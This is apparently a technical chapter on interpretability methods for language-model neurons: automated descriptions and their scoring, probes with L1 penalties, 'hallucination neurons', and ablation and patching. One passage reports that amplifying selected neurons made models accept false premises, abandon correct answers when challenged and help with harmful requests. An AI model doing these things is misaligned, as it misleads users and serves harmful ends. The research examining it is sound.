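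Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts could easily contain no activation to predict. The published scores therefore use ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but said that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. When they reran the method on neurons drawn at random from every layer, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and a smaller model as the simulator, the average score was 0.12.

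They also tried to improve the descriptions by changing how they presented the excerpts. Showing plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. It made no significant difference for GPT-4, so poor formatting doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

Human judges were much more generous. Five of the paper's authors rated GPT-4's descriptions from 1 to 5 against each neuron's recorded activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They rated descriptions only for neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, and those from the original prompt averaged about 4.4. Yet on neurons from the same group, the average simulation score in the rerun was only 0.23. A description can therefore look right to someone checking it against examples and still predict the neuron's activations poorly.

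Bills and colleagues also checked whether the correlation had anything to do with GPT-2's output. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Then they did the same with the neuron's average activation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the resulting score, which in simplified notation is

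ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the model's normal output, a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If the average activation moves the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations move it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. The team found that correlation tracked this score reasonably well, and they mostly used correlation because it is much cheaper.

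This check shows that errors in the simulated activations matter to the model, but not what the neuron is for. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely or add one to a count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" could get a perfect ablation score in either case.

Descriptions scored higher when a stronger model wrote them, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and in larger models. The team also searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe and raised the layer's average score from 0.147 to 0.718, though they had optimised the directions for this score.

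### Does the neuron activate when, and only when, the description fits?

A simulation score averages over whatever text the excerpts contain. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, instead chose text to expose mistakes in the descriptions. About 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the top 0.6%, had scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these, treating each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

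A neuron might not activate on text that fits its description, or it might activate on text that doesn't, so the researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

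Precision, the share of examples fitting the description on which the neuron was active, was 0.64. Recall, the share of activating examples that fit the description, was 0.50. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colours, was active on "violet" and "bakery" but not on "magenta".

These error rates are much better than chance, since pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 score of 0, against 0.56 for the real pairs. But they cover only the best-scoring descriptions, and those for the other 99.4% of neurons would presumably do worse. Within the sample, simulation scores were only weakly correlated with F1 (0.1), although all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely.

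Descriptions with scores above 0.8 can be wrong so often because the ten excerpts used for scoring seldom include the cases that would lower the score. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", with a description that also covers "2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.05%. The description therefore almost always gets a perfect score, though it is wrong about half of what it covers. Correlation can detect this error when the text includes such cases. Calculated over a large body of text in which the two years are equally common, it would be about 0.71. It was also one of the five scores that passed the tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

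Vague wording also makes the descriptions hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope unclear. "Pizza and related food items", for example, may or may not include pasta. Others name a general concept and then add "specifically" and a narrower one, so it is unclear which of the two the neuron should respond to. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language. Such descriptions would be easier to test, but a program that detects "mentions of regret" would be hard to write without using another neural network.

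### Does the neuron carry the concept?

Their other experiment tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. For example, a model that can do the task continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test a neuron, they record its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and substitute that value for the neuron's activation while the model processes the 2023 sentence. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

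Huang and colleagues applied this kind of swap to neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. Such descriptions make up 27% of the total. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions, and compared these groups with random neurons and with neurons picked by a simple count that favoured high activity on the concept's tokens and less activity on others.

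Swapping neurons picked by their GPT-4 descriptions mostly changed the answer no more often than swapping random ones. Number neurons did better than random, but far worse than the neurons picked by counting. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best counts accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So some neurons did carry these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

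The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. The test is all or nothing, so this result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it seems. A neuron that supplies a tenth of the model's information about the year would fail, even if "years" is a fair description of what it adds.

### The same unit in different texts

All of these methods begin with a unit's highest activations in some collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the results can depend heavily on the collection. They studied BERT, an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors. They took the final vector for a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, and found the sentences that gave each of the vector's 768 coordinates its highest values.

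In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have formed a clear and confident but incomplete interpretation.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the sentences that most activated a coordinate or random ones. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not which kind of set it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

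The top examples mislead for several reasons. A high activation can have many causes, and the text collection determines which ones appear. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 3 for a song title, 3 for a date and 3 for someone reaching into a pocket. Quora has plenty of song titles and few pockets, so the unit's top ten examples there will be about songs. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence has an extreme value, its neighbours usually do too. The top ten can then share a topic that the unit doesn't track anywhere else. People are also good at finding patterns. One annotator found 1.6 per set, while another found 0.56.

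A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly in the top tens. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all the places, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's equivalent of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that OpenAI described. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything, and random directions did just as well, with patterns in 82% of their sets. In AlexNet, by contrast, random rotations removed most of the matches with concepts. Neurons in an MLP block may therefore be more consistent across texts than BERT's coordinates, although their position in the network doesn't guarantee it.

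But sampling only the highest activations is a problem for any unit. OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, and GPT-4 wrote each description from the excerpts around the five highest peaks. If a neuron is clearly active on 1% of tokens, it has about 38,000 activations, and GPT-4 used almost none of them to write the description. Network dissection, which uses the top 0.5% of activations, would have used about 19,000. OpenAI did at least draw its excerpts from the model's own training data, which is much more varied than a collection of Quora questions.

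Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections, and they also examine the whole range of activations. They sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ordering passes in one collection only 1.7% of the time. Some coordinates do track something across all four collections, even if their top ten sentences are a bad way to find out what.

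### Newer descriptions, and descriptions of effects

In 2024 the interpretability start-up Transluce applied an improved version of OpenAI's method to neurons in Meta's Llama models. It fine-tuned one model to write descriptions and another to simulate activations, then generated several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best score. This makes good descriptions cheaper, but choosing by score also favours descriptions whose mistakes don't lower their score. Describing other units has become cheaper too. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

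Other researchers let the describing model run its own tests. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system for image networks in which GPT-4V proposes an input, checks how the unit responds and plans the next experiment. For example, it can edit a picture to remove a suspected cause of the response. This partly fixes the sampling problem, because the system can look for counterexamples instead of relying on a collection to contain them.

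None of this shows what a neuron adds to the output. The OLMo neuron that responds to talk of the present and promotes the word "these" would still get a description about the present. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes testing descriptions against both the texts that activate a unit and the unit's effect on the output. It compares the usual descriptions, written from top activations, with two kinds written from the output side. The output-side descriptions were often more abstract versions of the usual ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither did alone. Combining all three methods worked best on both tests. Output-side descriptions are more useful for steering a model, because a description of the texts that activate a unit doesn't predict the effect of increasing its activation.

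Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither texts nor a describing model. They compare a feature's input weights with the vectors that represent tokens entering the model, and its output weights with those for tokens leaving it. If the ten best matches are close variants of each other, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "freezing", they count the feature as having a clear meaning on that side. In Llama 3.1 8B, features with a clear input meaning were common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Features with a clear output meaning were almost absent in the earliest layers but made up over half of those in the last layer. A method that uses only one side will therefore find few clear meanings in part of the network. The shares depend on where Liu and Deng set their cutoffs, but the trend with depth remained when they varied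 the cutoffs.

These results are for SAE features, and ordinary neurons may be harder to describe. Liu and Deng report that an earlier attempt to describe neurons by the next token they predict generally did worse than a simple baseline.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that studies which ask crowd workers to judge written descriptions usually show them only the highest-activating inputs, and that this makes the results unreliable. Their own evaluation is broader but covers only descriptions of what activates a unit. They write that rigorous tests of descriptions of a unit's effects will need a different method.

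Liu and Deng attempted one such test. They set features with a clear output meaning to zero and measured the change in the score of each feature's best-matching token. They paired each of these features with a comparable one that had no clear meaning. The change was larger for the feature with a clear meaning in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, and usually many times larger. But they ran the test on the text that activated each feature most, so the results don't show whether the description also holds at the weaker activations that make up most of a feature's use.

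## Statistical selection of neurons that predict a property

A researcher using a probe starts with a property, such as whether a word is a verb or whether an answer is false, and looks for the neurons that predict it. This is the reverse of describing a neuron, where the researcher starts with the neuron and looks for a concept that fits it. Probing usually produces a set of neurons, and the evidence for that set is how accurately it predicts the property.

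### How a penalty selects neurons

The usual probe is logistic regression. It gives every neuron i a weight θ_i and turns the activations x_i into a probability that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ θ_i x_i)))

A typical study has only a few thousand labelled examples. With so many more neurons, and therefore weights, than examples, countless different sets of weights will usually fit the examples perfectly, and most of them use every neuron a little. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the size of the weights, and training minimises

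−Σ log p(correct label) + λ Σ |θ_i|

The second term is the L1 penalty. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly zero if that increase improves the fit by less than 0.01λ. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. The L2 penalty, λ Σ θ_i², adds only 0.0001λ for the same increase, so it shrinks weights but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

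The L1 penalty can drop an informative neuron when it is correlated with another. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe's weights on them must sum to 2. The L1 penalty is 2λ whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). If the activations then differ slightly and one neuron happens to fit the training examples better, it can get all the weight, even though the other is about as informative. The L2 penalty is 4λ, 2λ and 4λ for the same splits, so it favors equal weights. The *elastic net* adds both penalties, which still removes most neurons but tends to keep correlated ones together.

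The penalty also favours neurons with large values, because they need smaller weights to have the same influence as neurons with small values, unless the researcher first rescales all neurons to the same spread.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known neuron found this way predates transformers. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network's only task was to predict the next byte. They then fitted L1-penalised logistic regression to the network's final state on labelled reviews, looked at which units contributed most, and found one that tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

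The comparison shows that the other 4,095 units add little once this unit is included. It doesn't quite support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that a single number holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, because the other units might predict sentiment nearly as well without it. Testing this would require training a probe on the other units alone. The unit's final value also may not summarise a whole review. The unit tracks local sentiment as the text goes along, and Radford and colleagues suspected that on long documents the final state mostly reflects the last few sentences.

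They also tested whether the unit affects the output by holding its value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. One positive review begins "Best hammock ever!" This is better evidence than the probe that the network uses the unit, but the paper prints only a few samples and doesn't report how often the sentiment matched or what happens when some other unit is fixed. The negative samples also contain some praise ("Great little item"), which may be because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data.

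Radford and colleagues left open why the network represented sentiment in one unit, but suggested that its gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage concepts to line up with single units. MLP neurons form a privileged basis for the same reason.

### Ranking neurons for grammar

Most properties don't have such an obvious unit, so researchers began to rank all the neurons. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) did this for recurrent translation and language models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* They trained an elastic-net probe to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. For each label, they sorted the neurons by their absolute weight in the probe and took the top few that together held a small percentage of the total. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding the newly included neurons to the ranking each time.

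Some of the highly ranked neurons looked specialised. The ten words that most activated neuron 1925 of an English–French model were nine names of months and "presidential". Only a couple of neurons accounted for a quarter of the total weight for months, compared with several dozen for nouns and verbs.

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues gave the probe only the top or bottom tenth of the neurons, first with its original weights and then after retraining it on those neurons alone. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translation model:

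| Neurons available to the probe | Original weights | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The impressive results in the middle column are nearly circular, because the ranking came from those same weights. The last column is better evidence of where the information is. The bottom tenth of neurons contains most of what the probe needs, and the original probe gave these neurons low weights only because better ones were available. So a low rank, or a weight of zero, doesn't mean that a neuron lacks the information.

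A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag reaches 91.6% accuracy. The probe on all neurons beats this by only two points, and the retrained probe on the top tenth does worse than the table. The probe may therefore mostly recognise individual words, and many of the top neurons may help to identify words rather than parts of speech.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the quality of a neuron ranking from the quality of the probe, which earlier studies had measured together. If a probe does well on the neurons it ranks highest, the ranking may be good, or the probe may be good enough to succeed with almost any neurons.

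"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" compares three ways to rank neurons. The first uses the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second uses a probe that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve, and at each step adds the neuron that most improves accuracy. The third, which the paper introduces, needs no probe. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, it computes each neuron's average activation for each value and ranks the neurons by the difference.

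They then tested each probe with the other's ranking, and with random and reversed rankings, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons, for at least some numbers of neurons. Someone who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have credited the ranking for an advantage that came from the probe. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the bell-curve ranking than with its own.

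Part of the bell-curve probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task in which every word gets a random label. A probe can only do well on that task by memorising each word's label, so they subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. With enough neurons, the bell-curve probe always had the lower score of the two probes.

They also pointed out that a model may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, they shifted the top neurons' activations from their average for one value of the property towards their average for another, and counted how often the model's predicted word took on the new value but otherwise stayed the same. If the property is tense, "makes" should become "made". "Prepared" doesn't count, because it is a different verb.

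For the gender of Spanish words, shifting the 50 neurons in layer 2 with the largest difference in averages produced errors in 49% of predictions. In 37% of all predictions, the model gave the right word in the wrong gender, which is the intended effect. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced errors in 1% of predictions, none of them of the intended kind. A neuron that seems unimportant when ablated to zero may therefore still have a clear effect when moved to a value that means something else.

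The rankings that did well in probing did not always do well in the intervention test. For the number of Spanish words in the last layer, the bell-curve ranking produced the intended change in 16% of predictions with 140 neurons, while the ranking by difference in averages produced it in 40% with 80 neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the ranking by averages is better at finding neurons that the model uses. This is probably partly right, but the test favours that ranking. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, so the ranking picks the neurons that move furthest. On English tense, the linear ranking had a slightly larger effect in all three layers, though with about twice as many neurons.

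The neurons here are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in multilingual versions of BERT. The exact figures may therefore not apply to MLP neurons, but the two distinctions do, because they don't depend on the kind of unit.

### Limiting the probe to k neurons

An L1 penalty controls the number of neurons only indirectly, through λ. A *k-sparse probe* sets the limit directly by allowing at most k nonzero weights. Researchers can then see how accuracy changes as k grows. The threshold on the sentiment unit is a probe with k = 1. If a probe predicts a property well only when it uses dozens of neurons, no single neuron should be labeled with that property.

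Finding the exact set of k neurons that best predicts a property takes too much computation, so researchers use a ranking or another approximation. Gurnee and colleagues formalised the approach for language models in 2023. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), Gurnee's team found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single property of the context, but warned that the method couldn't prove this.

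### Hallucination neurons

In the most prominent recent claim of this kind, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers). Other researchers have made similar claims about neurons for skills, safety, particular languages and single facts ("knowledge neurons").

Gao and colleagues selected the neurons as follows:

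1. *Collect answers.* They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer.
2. *Find the answer itself.* GPT-4o marked the tokens that state the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" could be treated separately.
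3. *Measure each neuron's contribution.* At each token, they divided the length of the vector that the neuron adds by the length of the MLP block's whole output. They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. *Train the probe.* An L1-penalised logistic regression learned to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of true answers and all filler.
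5. *Keep the positive weights.* Neurons with a positive weight, which contribute more when the answer is false, became the "H-neurons".

The measure in step 3 ignores the sign of the activation, so an H-neuron may have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

The test used one sampled answer to each new question, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing gives 50%. The baseline was a probe that used the same number of random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons make up about 0.01% of the total, or roughly 35. The probe using them reached 76.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, against 62.0% for the baseline. The same probe reached 70.7% on questions from Google searches (NQ-Open) and 71.0% on biomedical questions (BioASQ), also 11 to 15 points above the baseline.

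Across six models and four sets of questions, the selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine with an invented name. The selected neurons scored 43.1%, which is worse than guessing, and random ones scored 50.6%. This result weakens the claim that the neurons capture a general signal of hallucination, although the method doesn't fail on such questions in every model, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.7% on them.

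If the selected neurons predict a property better than random neurons do, this shows only that they contain more information about it than average. In Mistral 7B, about 160 random neurons detected invented answers with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the selected ones, so much of the signal in that case is spread widely over the network.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons drive "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one form. There were exceptions to the pattern. Gemma 3 4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often as the factor began to increase, but less often at higher factors. The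 paper describes no matching test with random neurons, so it's hard to know how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

### Would another set of neurons do as well?

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They applied five diagnostics, of which three ask whether L1 would choose the same neurons again:

- *Correlation.* For each selected neuron, is there an unselected one whose values correlate with it above 0.7?
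- *Stability.* If the probe trains on different random resamples of the data, how similar are the selected sets? They measured this with the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to sets of neurons.
- *L1 against L2.* How many of the selected neurons are also among the most heavily weighted ones when the probe uses an L2 penalty?

For Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Overlap between resamples | Also chosen by L2 |
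|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons had a highly correlated partner. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means that they share six or seven neurons, so a few of the named neurons depend on which questions were in the sample. We would expect this if L1 picks somewhat arbitrarily from groups of similar neurons.

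These figures don't prove that the partners could replace the selected neurons. At a correlation of 0.7, two neurons share about half of their variance, and that half may be unrelated to hallucination. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are rules of thumb, and they don't give the correlation figure for randomly chosen neurons. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons from the data, train a new probe on the rest, and see how much accuracy falls.

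The neurons selected on NQ-Open and those selected on BioASQ do not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe separated true from false BioASQ answers with an AUC of 0.809. Two different sets of neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, although the BioASQ probe did better (0.969). No neuron was selected on all three question sets. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 came closest to a stable choice. The probe selected it on TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and on BioASQ in MedGemma.

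In their replication, Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, unlike Gao and colleagues. They also fixed the strength of the penalty, while Gao and colleagues tuned it, partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed. This difference in the penalty probably explains why Cavus and colleagues selected far fewer neurons. The most important difference is that they counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that says "I don't know" ten times in a row therefore goes into the "hallucinated" group even though it hasn't hallucinated, so some of the selected neurons may track refusal.

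Cavus and colleagues also say they exceeded the original detection results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, which they attribute to a different model family. But the gaps they quote (14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points) are exactly those in the original results for Gemma 3 4B. The gaps are also calculated differently, since theirs are AUC minus 0.5 and the original ones are accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons. Detection does replicate at about the same level. On balanced accuracy, their TriviaQA probe scored 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, against 77%, 71% and 71% in the original.

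### Does the signal extend beyond factual questions?

All of these tests used short factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained probes in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. Probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on the task they were trained for, but only 0.563 on the others. Transfer between law and science was better, with an AUC of about 0.7. The selected neurons also varied between random seeds, with an average overlap of 0.467.

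Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has different mechanisms in different domains. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, which makes their results weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model that misjudges the tone of a financial news item, or picks the wrong option in a science quiz, has made a mistake without inventing anything.

This could also explain their strangest result, that some probes did much worse than chance on a new task. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUC of only 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. A simpler possibility is that the probe only detects whether the answer is "yes". If the model says "yes" too often on code questions and too rarely on moral ones, such a probe would predict errors on code but tend to flag correct answers as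 errors on moral judgement. Some of the comparisons also rest on as few as 26 examples.

### Does suppressing the neurons reduce hallucination?

The two re-examinations disagree about whether the neurons have an effect. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero on 500 new questions, with five random seeds, and report a significant effect "beyond random baselines". The numbers are the shares of answers that were correct:

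| | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy more (up 1.8 points) than suppressing the selected ones did (down 0.9). The reported p-values, below 0.001 and 0.026, come from comparing suppression with the unchanged model. That comparison shows that setting the selected neurons to zero has an effect, but it doesn't test whether the effect is larger than that of setting other neurons to zero, as the claim requires.

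If the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models. One explanation is that the models guessed less and refused more. That would fit the over-compliance theory, but accuracy can't show it because refusals count as wrong here. Another is that some of the suppressed neurons had negative weights and were helping the models answer correctly. A third is that the suppression damaged the models generally, which Cavus and colleagues say they can't rule out because they didn't test the models' other abilities.

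In three models, Vaddi and Vaddi found that setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations had no larger effect. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it. That seems the best reading of the evidence on factual accuracy, but it doesn't directly contradict the original experiments, because Gao and colleagues measured compliance. Settling whether these neurons in particular affect compliance would require repeating Gao and colleagues' scaling tests with control neurons that contribute as much to the MLP block's output as the selected ones do. An L1 penalty tends to favour neurons with large contributions, so randomly chosen neurons might have less effect simply because they contribute less.

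## Changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect

A probe can pick out neurons that predict a property even if the model makes no use of them. To find out whether the model does use a neuron, researchers overwrite its activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run. Suppose the question is whether a neuron helps a model to continue "The boys near the car" with "greet" instead of "greets". An experiment on this involves four choices:

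1. *Inputs.* The sentences should have both singular and plural subjects. Some should also have a second noun of the opposite number, such as "car" after "boys", so that a model can't get them right by following the nearest noun.
2. *A measure.* A common one is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes "greet" e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as "greets". If changing the neuron lowers the difference to 0.5, "greet" is only 1.6 times as likely. It is still the model's first choice, though, so a measure of accuracy would show no effect.
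3. *A replacement value* for the neuron's activation.
4. *A control set.* Researchers change some other neurons in the same way, to see how much harm such a change does anywhere.

### The replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement, because the MLP block then adds nothing along the neuron's column. But zero may be far from any value that the neuron normally takes. Suppose a neuron's activation is −6 when the subject is plural and −4 when it is singular, and each unit of activation changes the logit difference by 0.3. Replacing the activation with its mean, −5, changes the logit difference by 0.3. Replacing it with zero changes the difference by 1.8 for a plural subject and 1.2 for a singular one, which is five times as much on average. Most of that change comes from removing a constant contribution that has nothing to do with the subject's number, so someone who used zero would greatly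 overestimate the neuron's importance.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that neuron 1712 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B helps the model mark a sum as even. They also note that its activation is always negative, so its mean can't be zero. They removed the neuron only by setting its activation to zero, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from removing that mean rather than the variation around it.

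Setting activations to zero can also hide an effect. When Antverg and Belinkov set 50 coordinates of BERT to zero, the model's output barely changed, but moving the same coordinates towards their values for the other grammatical gender changed many of the output words.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains such results by separating two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes the information that the component carried about this particular input. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what other components carry and push later activations to values that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know how important a component is should measure only deletion.

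They address this by replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's inputs, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. The expected damage from a randomly drawn value is an average of the damage from each possible value, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. The best constant removes just as much information about the input as zero, the mean or a random draw, so any extra damage from those must come from spoofing.

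Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using prompts in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone. The model should continue with "John". They measured how far each replacement moved the model from its own normal predictions:

| Replacement | Value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
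|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | value on another random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | value on the same prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, replacing the activation with the best constant did about a ninth as much damage as replacing it with zero. The counterfactual replacement comes close to the best constant because it keeps everything about the prompt except the names. But it needs a matching prompt for every input, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one.

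These figures are for attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A single neuron adds much less to the residual stream, so replacing its activation is less likely to push later activations out of their usual range, and the gaps may be smaller. Replacing a neuron's activation with the best constant can make the neuron look unimportant when the test inputs are too similar. If every test sentence has a plural subject, the best constant for a neuron that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural is its value for plurals, and the measured damage is close to zero. A mean taken over the same sentences has the same problem.

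### Removing, keeping, scaling and patching

Arora and colleagues' tests for necessity (remove the set) and sufficiency (keep only the set) also work for a single neuron, which can pass either test and fail the other. If two neurons both carry the subject's number, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. A neuron that carries the number to a later layer may be necessary but not sufficient, because other neurons have to read it. The sufficiency test is much easier to pass if the researcher removes only the other neurons in one layer rather than every other neuron in the model.

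Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor, as Gao and colleagues did with the hallucination neurons. It can show that the neuron affects the output, but a factor of 3 may produce activations, and therefore effects, that never occur in ordinary text.

*Activation patching* copies the activation from one input to another. In the form given by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the effect is

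Δ = f(x_corrupted, with a set to a(x_clean)) − f(x_corrupted)

where f is the measure, a is the activation, and the clean and corrupted inputs differ in the property of interest. Suppose the logit difference in favour of "greet" is −3 for "The boy near the car" and 3 for "The boys near the car". If copying one neuron's activation from the second sentence to the first raises the difference to −1, the neuron has carried a third of the way from singular to plural. Copying in the other direction tests how much the model loses without the correct value. The two results can differ a lot, for example when a second neuron can keep the verb plural by itself.

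A patched activation is a value the neuron actually takes, but its combination with the other neurons' activations may still be abnormal. For example, the patched neuron may indicate a plural subject while all the others indicate a singular one.

### Estimating effects from gradients

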